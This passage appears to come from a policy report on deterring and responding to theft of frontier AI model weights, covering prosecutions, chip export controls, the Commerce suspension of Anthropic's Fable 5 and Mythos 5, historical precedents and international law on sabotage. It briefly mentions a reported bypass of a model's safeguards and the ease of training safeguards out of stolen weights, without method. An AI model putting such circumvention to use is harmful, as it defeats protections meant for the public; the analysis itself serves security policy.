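Visa measures require even less evidence. Since 2020 a presidential proclamation has barred graduate students and researchers linked to organisations that support China's "military-civil fusion" policy, which directs civilian technology to the armed forces. Officials can apply it without accusing anyone of a crime. It would not have stopped Ding, who had lived in the United States since 2010 and was a permanent resident when he began copying. A visa ban can also hinder a prosecution, because a suspect who can't enter the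 country can't be arrested on arrival.

### Five officers who never stood trial

The best-known precedent for charging people who are out of reach dates from May 2014, when prosecutors in Pittsburgh charged five Chinese military officers with hacking five companies, including Westinghouse and US Steel, and a trade union. The officers belonged to Unit 61398, which Mandiant had exposed the year before. None of the five has stood trial. China protested by withdrawing from a joint working group on cyber issues.

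The indictment turned a private company's accusation into a formal one, with names, dates and stolen documents. With it, the US government also signaled to other governments and companies that it considered this kind of theft a crime. US Steel later cited Chinese hacking in a trade complaint but withdrew that part of its claim in 2017, so even a victim got limited practical use from the public record.

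Some evidence suggests that indictments deter hacking. FireEye found that intrusions by 72 groups it believed were based in China or supported Chinese interests had declined from mid-2014, before the American and Chinese presidents reached an understanding on commercial hacking in 2015. The timing is consistent with the indictment having had an effect, but FireEye also pointed to China's military reforms and wider public exposure. The decline did not last. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two hackers who had allegedly worked with China's Ministry of State Security and stolen from technology companies until that year. The work may have passed from soldiers to more careful intelligence contractors.

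A similar indictment would be useful after a theft of model weights, if the developer's records could support it, because it would show companies and allies how the theft was done. It would probably deter a state less than the 2014 indictment did. American officials argued then that governments may spy for national security but should not steal to enrich their companies. A frontier model has both military and commercial value, so a government that stole one could describe the theft as ordinary intelligence work.

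### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and other threats linked to China. It produced some serious cases, including Xu's. Prosecutors also pursued university scientists who had failed to disclose Chinese jobs or funding on grant forms. In 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases under the programme, of which only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

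Several of the university cases failed. Prosecutors accused Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, of hiding his Chinese affiliation from NASA. His first jury could not agree, and in 2021 Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted him because the evidence did not show that he knowingly broke the disclosure rules, according to the American Institute of Physics. The Justice Department dropped its charges against Gang Chen, a professor at MIT, in January 2022.

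The department argued that concealment mattered even without theft, because it reflected a systematic effort by the Chinese government to exploit American research. When Matthew Olsen, then head of its National Security Division, ended the programme in February 2022, he said he had found no evidence of racial bias in its decisions, but he accepted that grouping the cases under China's name had created a harmful perception of bias. China's talent programmes do reward people who bring knowledge back to China, and Ding applied to one. But an omission on a form is poor evidence of theft, and naming a programme after a country gives its prosecutors a reason to look for cases involving that country.

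Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022, and found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. The survey took place at the height of the controversy, worried people may have been more likely to answer, and thinking about leaving does not mean that someone will leave. Ruixue Jia and colleagues compared American life scientists who had worked with Chinese partners with those who had worked with partners elsewhere, and found that the first group became less productive after government investigations into foreign ties began. This is better evidence of harm, although those investigations began at a health research agency and were only partly connected to the initiative.

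The precedent applies directly to AI because the laboratories depend on researchers born in China. A campaign that drove some of them to Chinese competitors would transfer algorithmic secrets without any theft. Ding's prosecution avoided the main fault of the university cases because it began with copied files. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that his lawyers still accused prosecutors of improperly excluding jurors of Chinese descent, a claim Chhabria rejected.

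### After the secret has gone

A conviction can keep an insider from taking more files but can't retrieve those already stolen, and the employer can do much to prevent further theft on the first day by withdrawing access. Prosecution adds the power to search a home, seize devices and hold a suspect who is about to leave the country, so a quick arrest may limit the damage more than the sentence does.

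The deterrent effect on other employees depends on how likely they think they are to be caught. Suppose that an engineer earning $385,000 a year, Alfozan's reported salary at OpenAI, expects a punishment like Ding's. It would cost a year's pay, the restitution and the fine:

$385,000 + $189,000 + $25,000 = $599,000

With a one-in-five chance of conviction, the expected cost is about $120,000. A rival laboratory or a foreign investor could easily offer more. The figure excludes prison and a ruined career, which many people would fear more than losing the money. Raising the chance of conviction to four in five or making the penalty four times as heavy would each quadruple the expected cost. Criminologists generally find that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity, so spending on access records, which make conviction more likely, would probably deter more than longer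 sentences.

Trials also put evidence on record. Other laboratories can now look for the trick with notes and PDF files that Google missed for months. The law requires courts to protect trade secrets during a case, which should reassure companies that fear exposing them a second time. But defendants have a right to challenge the evidence against them, and cases against foreign companies can drag on until prosecutors have little left to prove. In July 2026, a few days into the trial, the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old case against Chinese steel companies accused of stealing DuPont's method for making a white pigment, according to Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial*. A jury had convicted Walter Liew, the California businessman who sold them the method, in 2014.

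## Using export controls against theft and diversion

Export controls can make a stolen model less useful even if nobody catches the thief. Running the model's weights requires chips, and American companies design most of the best ones. The US government hopes that limiting who gets those chips will lower the value of a theft and so discourage it. How well this works depends on what the thief wants the model for.

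### What a thief can do with a few chips

Nvidia's H200, an AI chip that went on sale in 2024, has 141 gigabytes of memory, and a standard server holds eight of them:

8 × 141 gigabytes = 1,128 gigabytes

The one-terabyte example model therefore fits on a single server, with 128 gigabytes left for the text it is processing. If the thief stored each parameter in half a byte, four chips would be enough. Two servers would run the model more easily, but they contain only 16 chips, and no export control can reliably keep that many from a state.

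Serving the public takes many more. Suppose that one server produces 2,000 tokens a second in total and that each user of a chatbot needs 20,000 tokens a day:

2,000 tokens × 86,400 seconds ÷ 20,000 tokens = 8,640 users per server

A service with 100 million daily users would need about 11,600 servers, or 93,000 chips.

A thief who wants to improve the model has to train it further. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so a trillion new tokens would require:

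6 × 1 trillion parameters × 1 trillion tokens = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

At a realistic speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a single H200 would need about 174,000 days.

| What the thief wants | H200 chips needed |
|---|---|
| One working copy | 8 to 16 |
| 5,000 AI agents working at once, at 40 tokens a second each | 800 |
| Training on another trillion tokens within 90 days | About 1,900 |
| A chatbot with 100 million daily users | About 93,000 |

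The speeds are assumptions, and many models use only some of their parameters for each token, which would cut the training figure considerably. Even so, an intelligence service using a stolen model to find flaws in foreign software needs about a hundredth as many chips as a company selling it to the public. Training the safeguards out of a stolen model also takes far less than a trillion tokens. Chip controls therefore protect the developer's market better than they prevent the most dangerous uses.

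Export controls on chips are more useful against the theft of training methods than the theft of weights, because a thief who steals methods still needs chips to train a model. That could make weights the more tempting target for a laboratory as short of chips as DeepSeek.

### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technology need an export licence and for which destinations. It also announces whether applications will face a "presumption of denial", under which it refuses nearly all of them, or "case-by-case review", which gives the applicant a real chance. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) limits sales of each product in China and Macau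 to half the quantity shipped to American customers, and requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The H200 falls within the rule's technical limits, so a Chinese company with a licence can legally buy the server in the example above.

The Entity List targets particular organisations. To add one, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has acted against American security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. A court would require much more, and BIS can act before any harm has occurred. Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* describes 80 organisations added in March 2025, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which BIS accused of developing models and chips for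 the Chinese military, and six subsidiaries of Inspur, a Chinese server maker already on the list.

Most advanced chips come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan and may never enter the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to them because TSMC uses American technology, software and machines. Some versions of the rule cover a type of product wherever it is going, and others cover sales to particular companies on the Entity List. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security added more versions in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

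Export controls can also apply within the United States, where releasing controlled technology to a foreign person counts as an export to that person's home country, according to Lawfare. A company may need a licence before a Chinese engineer can read a controlled design in California. This "deemed export" rule treats permanent residents like citizens, so it would not have restricted Linwei Ding when he began copying Google's files.

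In urgent cases, BIS can send an individual company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. Just Security notes that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment going to China.

### Renting chips abroad

For years Chinese companies could get around limits on chip imports by renting chips in other countries. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* (January 2025), the chip analyst Dylan Patel said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. That was roughly Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that selling computing power was a service outside its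 rules, because the seller "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes a BIS warning from May 2025 that training models for Chinese companies on rented chips could be a sign of military use. The warning made providers more cautious but did not ban ordinary rentals.

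On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule that restricts them directly, and it took effect three days later. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains when a supplier needs a licence. It needs one if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company based in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". To calculate this, BIS multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H200 can do about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, and Nvidia's newer B200 about 4,500 trillion:

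12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) = about 760 H200 chips

12,000,000 ÷ (4,500 × 8) = about 330 B200 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750 for the H200 and the older H100.

The threshold is too high to stop someone from running a stolen model, since 760 H200s could run 47 copies on two servers each. It is a much bigger obstacle to training. At the speed assumed above, 760 H200s would take about 230 days to train the example model on another trillion tokens, and more than ten years to complete 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the US government proposed in 2025 to start controlling weights.

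A restricted company might try to stay under the threshold by renting from several data centres, so the rule adds together sites that share computing resources or workloads. The company might also use a front company, so according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also covers anyone who uses the chips to train or supply models for a restricted company.

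Enforcement depends on suppliers and data centres knowing their customers. Suppliers have to ask whether a data centre's customers belong to companies in restricted countries. If the data centre won't answer, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Suppliers also have to warn buyers that a later change of use could require a licence. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

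Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that a separate licence requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions between approved organisations.

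The limit on renting does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees. The exemption spares a large and mostly harmless business, but a dishonest customer could easily claim to be running such a system, since a data centre usually can't see what its customers' chips are calculating.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought its existing powers were not enough. The House passed such a bill, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), but BIS acted before the bill became law. A data-centre company could argue in court that BIS has exceeded its authority, although the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export decisions from the usual grounds for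 judicial review.

### Megaspeed

The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that on 23 November Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, the list's first additions since October 2025. Megaspeed is a Singapore data-centre company whose former executive had a relationship with Jensen Huang. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the seven would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation but has not charged Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Another of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore unit of Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Alibaba called the unit's listing "erroneous".

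Commerce was slow to blacklist Megaspeed. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the investigation began in 2024 and that officials asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list in June 2025, 17 months before Commerce acted. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce for the delay. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that Senator Pete Ricketts had proposed a bill to force a decision within 30 days.

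Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that the listing would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy Nvidia's AI chips. TSMC makes most of those chips in Taiwan, and BIS had left out "Footnote 4", a label that subjects a listed company to a version of the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to some goods made abroad. BIS rejected this reading and said that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful, wherever it was made. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* largely supports BIS, because another version of the rule already covers advanced AI chips worldwide. The listing also means that BIS will presume that any licence application should be denied. Leaving out Footnote 4 may still matter for less powerful chips, which the worldwide version of the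 rule does not cover.

A listing affects only future purchases. NextShark, citing trade records reviewed by Bloomberg, reports that Megaspeed had already bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba. The remote-access threshold is 760 H200s, which would cost about $30 million if each chip and its share of a server cost $40,000. Megaspeed spent roughly 150 times that amount, so the new remote-access rule may hurt its business more than the listing does.

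Governments in the region can act where BIS can't. American agents need their permission even to enter a data centre and count the chips. Malaysia said it would tell its data centres not to host or serve any of the seven companies, and both Malaysia and Singapore were investigating whether equipment had gone on to undeclared destinations.

### The listings that Washington postponed

Reuters reported in June 2026 that the United States had held off adding more than 100 firms to the Entity List, including DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT, reportedly to avoid upsetting relations with Beijing during a trade truce. Officials had also left DeepSeek out of the additions made to the list in March 2025.

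The delay in listing DeepSeek probably has little effect on its access to chips. Its headquarters are in China, so suppliers already need a licence to sell it advanced AI chips anywhere. A listing would extend that requirement to ordinary American software and equipment and make refusal more likely. The delay does more harm to the credibility of the Entity List, which is supposed to reflect evidence about a company's conduct. If Washington times listings to suit diplomacy, a laboratory considering a theft may expect its government to protect it from being listed. On the other hand, Washington can use the threat of a listing in talks, and would lose that leverage once the listing was in force unless it was willing to remove it.

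### Controls on weights

BIS has also tried to control models directly. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* created a licence requirement for exporting the weights of certain advanced models. It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, and left out models whose weights were already public. If all its parameters took part in every calculation, the example model would reach that threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens:

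10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 1 trillion) = about 17 trillion tokens

A more efficient model could be just as capable and stay below it.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework, which also set worldwide limits on chip sales. The remote-access rule formally repealed the framework, including its control on weights, in November 2026. No American export rule now specifically covers a frontier model's weights.

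The export control on model weights would not have stopped a theft directly, because spies do not apply for licences. It could have made developers more careful about storing copies abroad, and it could have helped prosecutors. Wilfully breaking export controls carries up to 20 years in prison, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant meant to help a foreign government. The espionage case against Ding failed on that point. Congress could restore this advantage for prosecutors with a narrow ban on taking unpublished frontier weights out of the country without the owner's permission. Such a ban would not require honest developers to get a licence for every foreign server.

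### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 Commerce tried to control access to a model rather than possession of its weights. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, was available only to selected customers. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter required a licence before the company gave any foreign person, "wherever located", access to either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

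Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the letter's legal basis. One power, from the 2018 act, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Another lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick gave that risk as his reason and that Commerce had never used the emerging-technology power before.

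The immediate cause was a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, which Amazon had found, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic replied that the method revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

Commerce eased the restrictions after two weeks with a second letter, dated 26 June, that let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, Commerce lifted the controls on both models. By then, Anthropic had promised to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable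 5 AI model*).

The Harvard Law Review describes it as unsettled whether a model's reply to someone abroad counts as an export. The customer receives text rather than the model's weights, which resembles the computing services that BIS had said were outside its rules. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought a reply was not an export. He called the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models Looks Increasingly*. (An API lets other software use a model.) Lawfare described the legal framework as at least plausible on its face.

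The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the Commerce Department's letter the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Commerce acted within three days of the release, which helps in an emergency. But the letter cut off American security teams that were using the models for defence. It would not have stopped a thief who already had the weights, and it could have locked out some of the engineers best able to fix the problem. A requirement limited to named countries or customers would have done less damage, although Anthropic would still have needed reliable identity checks to comply.

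### Smuggling, delays and Chinese chips

CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, a wide range that reflects how little is known about the total. Its middle estimate of 140,000 chips would be enough to run 8,750 copies of the example model at 16 chips each. Tom's Hardware's *US to patch loopholes that allow China to buy banned AI GPUs* reports that in August 2024 more than 70 sellers in China were advertising restricted chips, some promising complete servers within weeks. The middle estimate is still small compared with the millions of chips that American companies buy, so the controls can restrict a whole industry without stopping any particular buyer.

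Diversion can also begin at the factory. In 2024 researchers found a chip made by TSMC inside one of Huawei's AI processors, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. An intermediary had apparently ordered the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which required foundries to check more carefully whom they were making advanced chips for. The November 2026 rule tightened those checks further. Holland & Knight warns that it will immediately disrupt chip designers in Israel that BIS has not already approved.

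The best evidence that the controls work comes from Chinese developers. DeepSeek's head, Liang Wenfeng, told investors about a shortage of Huawei chips, though he had a reason to emphasise it, since it helped explain why he needed money and time. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips and had gone back to Nvidia's. DeepSeek had commercial and political reasons to make Huawei's chips work, so its return to Nvidia is hard to dismiss.

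China is replacing some American chips with its own. A senior Commerce official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Nvidia makes. Z.AI has kept releasing strong models since it was added to the Entity List in January 2025. Export controls also guarantee Huawei customers who can't buy from its best competitor. In the long run, the controls could reduce American influence over Chinese computing power, although Beijing was already supporting domestic chip makers before the main controls began in 2022. Distillation can also partly make up for a shortage of chips.

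### Beijing's retaliation

China can also restrict exports. On 3 December 2024, a day after the United States announced new chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these materials in electronics and weapons.

In September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Without the rule, a listed company could buy through a subsidiary with a different name. On 9 October China announced much wider controls on rare-earth metals. These covered some foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese material, an approach much like the American foreign direct product rule. After Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, both governments suspended their new rules for a year. The American suspension runs from 10 November 2025 to 9 November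 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025).

The Affiliates Rule lasted about six weeks. A government that wants to list a laboratory for theft should therefore find alternative suppliers of these metals or build up stocks first. Beijing also has to be careful, because every cut in supply encourages other countries to open their own mines.

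### CoCom and the Toshiba–Kongsberg case

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries through CoCom, an informal committee that began work in Paris around 1950. Members agreed on lists of sensitive goods, and any member could block another's request for an exception. Each country enforced the lists under its own laws.

CoCom's most famous failure became public in 1987. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, delivered computer-controlled milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad, which could use them to shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state arms company, supplied the controllers. The sellers told their governments that the equipment was a simpler type that CoCom allowed. CoCom learned of the lie in December 1985 from a former employee of a trading company involved in the deal, not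 from an inspector. American officials said the machines had made Soviet submarines much quieter, although the Soviet navy had started making them quieter before the machines arrived.

A Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen (about $16,000 at the time) and gave two executives suspended sentences. The US Congress imposed a much heavier penalty by banning the company's products for three years. Toshiba's chairman and president also resigned, though a subsidiary had made the sale.

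The methods apply almost directly to AI chips, since chip smugglers also use false paperwork, intermediaries and respectable companies. The case strongly supports rewarding informants, as the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would do. Punishing the parent company also gave other manufacturers a reason to watch their subsidiaries, and similar penalties might make Nvidia and server makers investigate suspicious buyers sooner.

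CoCom itself is harder to copy. It broke up in 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and does not let members veto one another's exports. Malaysia and Singapore, where much of the diversion allegedly takes place, never belonged to CoCom and profit from hosting data centres for both sides. CoCom also dealt with a few large machines that stayed in one factory, whereas Nvidia sells millions of chips that smugglers can move or owners can rent out. A similar system would suit chipmaking machines better than chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Each is enormous and needs regular servicing, and the Dutch government has not allowed their sale to China.

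### A. Q. Khan and the nuclear suppliers

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working in 1972 for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He had access to designs for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate the uranium needed for a bomb. At the end of 1975 he left for Pakistan with copies of designs and the names of the companies that made the parts. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict two years later because he had not been properly summoned.

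Pakistan first enriched uranium in 1978 and probably needed several more years to make enough for a weapon. Khan's buyers got special steel, valves and electrical equipment from European firms, often legally, because export control lists covered complete enrichment plants but few of their parts. Supplier governments added detailed lists of centrifuge parts in 1984. In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's nuclear programme, they agreed to control equipment that also had civilian uses. Khan's network evaded these controls for years and sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2003, the authorities stopped a ship carrying parts from a Malaysian factory to Libya.

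Supplier controls could similarly delay someone who steals a training method, if the controls cover components and front companies as well as finished machines. They protect much less against the theft of weights. Khan needed thousands of working centrifuges before what he stole was useful to the Pakistani army, while the example model needs only one server.

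## Retaliating and deterring by sabotage

Export controls and prosecutions leave a stolen model in the thief's hands, so some American analysts want the government to retaliate or to slow a rival's AI work directly. Mahmood urges the United States to "go on offense" against China, but his five recommendations are milder: practices against distillation, protection for whistleblowers, security standards, practice attacks on American laboratories and an intelligence estimate of Chinese AI. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) goes further, recommending that American policymakers rehearse intervening to keep China from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs as well as people on a wide variety of tasks.

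### From expulsions to air strikes

The mildest response is to expel spies who work as diplomats. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, a government can do this at any time without giving a reason, so it doesn't have to reveal how it caught them. France expelled 47 Soviet officials in April 1983, after Vladimir Vetrov's documents showed how Moscow acquired Western technology. Expulsions disrupt recruitment by embassy staff but do little against hackers who work from their own country. The other side often responds in kind. In July 2020 the United States closed China's consulate in Houston, calling it a centre of spying and technology theft, and China closed the American consulate in Chengdu within a week.

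A government can also disrupt the computers that foreign hackers use. In 2018 the Pentagon adopted a policy called "defend forward", under which military hackers try to stop attacks at their source. That November, according to The Washington Post, US Cyber Command blocked the internet access of a Russian company that ran fake social media accounts, to keep it from interfering in the congressional elections.

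These operations interrupt attackers, but there is little evidence that they deter them. Two years later, Russian intelligence officers carried out the SolarWinds break-in. Defending forward would be most useful against a theft of weights in progress, since someone copying a terabyte through a slow connection needs working servers for weeks. It can't reach a finished copy on an offline drive.

A state can exploit theft by feeding the thief false information. Gus Weiss, a White House official who helped plan such an operation against the Soviet Union, wrote in 1996 that the CIA had used Vetrov's lists of wanted technology to supply faulty goods, including computer chips, turbines and plans for chemical plants. Thomas Reed, another former official, wrote in a 2004 book that altered software had also caused a huge explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. No independent evidence of sabotage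 has appeared, and a former KGB officer who had served in the region denied it. The "Farewell" operation, named after Vetrov's French codename, is therefore a reasonable precedent for deceiving thieves but a poor one for causing physical damage with altered software.

The deception should work fairly well in AI too. A laboratory that steals a training method can't ask the owner whether it works, and may have to pay for a large training run to find out. Small tests would expose many fakes, but the thief would then have to test everything it stole, which makes stealing less worthwhile. The main danger is that the owner's engineers may follow the false instructions unless they are warned. Each person warned could also leak the secret.

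Sabotaging a rival's project is a much larger step. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report, suggesting that cyberattacks on a leading state's AGI systems "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Mahmood imagines China carrying out this kind of attack, by deleting American developers' saved models or taking their data centres offline, and calls it "a substantial escalation". An American government considering such an attack on China should assume that Chinese officials would see it roughly as Mahmood does.

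The usual precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that journalists attributed to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged it. In 2009 and 2010 it damaged about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. American officials told The New York Times that the wider sabotage campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, disputed this in 2013, pointing out that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium had grown over the period. The worm also spread beyond its target, infecting roughly 100,000 computers, about 40 per cent of them outside Iran.

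An AI laboratory could recover from damage to its software faster than Iran could replace centrifuges. If it saves a copy of its model every hour and notices the tampering after three days, it loses about three days of training, plus the time it takes to make sure the attacker has gone. Damaged chips would cause a longer delay, especially in China, where export controls make them hard to replace. Sabotage can also make engineers distrust their equipment. Of the effects seen in Iran, this one might carry over best to AI, because training runs so often fail for ordinary reasons.

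On 1 March 2026, during a wider conflict with the United States, Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain, and the attacks caused outages in the region, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026). Iran later threatened a $30 billion data centre in the Emirates belonging to Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure project, but did not strike it. The episode shows that cheap drones can reach expensive computers, but it is weak evidence about a strike on China or the United States, because both have nuclear weapons.

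Israel's attack on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor, is a better test of what a strike achieves. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in June 1981, before it had begun operating, removing one possible source of plutonium. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that the attack led Iraq to begin a secret weapons programme with far more money and political support. Others think Saddam Hussein would have sought a bomb anyway. Inspectors learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

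A strike on a data centre could have a similar result. The developer would keep its staff, its methods and probably copies of its weights, and could move the work to rented or hidden sites that foreign intelligence agencies know less about. In a more recent case, after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, international inspectors could no longer verify where the country's highly enriched uranium was.

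### What international law allows

No treaty generally prohibits peacetime spying. States punish spies under their own laws, but most states also spy, and few argue that stealing another state's secrets in itself violates international law. The method can still violate it, as when agents bug an embassy. A foreign intelligence service that copied an American model's weights would therefore commit crimes under American law but might not break international law.

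Sabotage may break one of three rules of international law. The first protects sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory. France and the Netherlands hold that a cyber operation can violate sovereignty, while Britain denies that there is a separate rule of this kind for cyber operations. The second bans intervention, or coercing another state in matters it is entitled to decide for itself. Corrupting a training run to make a government abandon its AI policy could qualify. The third is the United Nations Charter's ban on the threat or use of force. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that its experts agreed Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed about whether it was an "armed attack", the graver category that gives the victim a right of self-defence.

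| Response | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Expelling diplomats | Lawful at any time |
| Letting a thief take false documents | Probably lawful, unless the deception causes damage abroad |
| Disabling hackers' servers in another country | Disputed; may violate sovereignty |
| Deleting or corrupting a rival's model | Probably violates sovereignty in most states' view; may be unlawful intervention |
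| Destroying a data centre | Use of force; lawful only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval |

A state can sometimes take a "countermeasure", an act that would otherwise be unlawful, in response to another state's breach of international law. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 rules, the victim must direct the countermeasure at the state that committed the breach. If it blames the wrong state and acts against it, the victim has itself broken the law. The countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury, must not involve force and should be reversible where possible. Before acting, the victim should normally demand that the other state stop, and it must end the countermeasure once that state complies.

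Retaliation for theft fits these conditions poorly. Espionage may not break any international rule, so a state whose model weights are stolen may have no right to take countermeasures. It would then be limited to acts that are lawful anyway, such as expulsions and most sanctions. Countermeasures must also aim to make the other state stop or repair the harm. Corrupting a Chinese model purely to punish an earlier theft would fail this test even if China had broken the law. Sabotage in response to continuing sabotage has a stronger legal basis, if it stays below the level of force.

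### When a threat of punishment deters

If the cost of attempting an attack is small enough to ignore, the earlier condition for an attack becomes simpler, and the attacker holds back when

*aC > sG*

Here *s* is the chance of success, *G* the gain, *a* the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and responds, and *C* the penalty. Suppose that the attack has an even chance of success, the gain is worth 10 units and the victim has a 30 per cent chance of responding:

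0.5 × 10 ÷ 0.3 = about 17

The penalty has to exceed about 17 units, well above the value of the prize. If better security halves the chance of success to 0.25, the penalty needed also halves, to just over 8. Doubling the chance of identifying the attacker and responding has the same effect.

| Chance of success (*s*) | Penalty needed if *a* = 0.1 | If *a* = 0.3 | If *a* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
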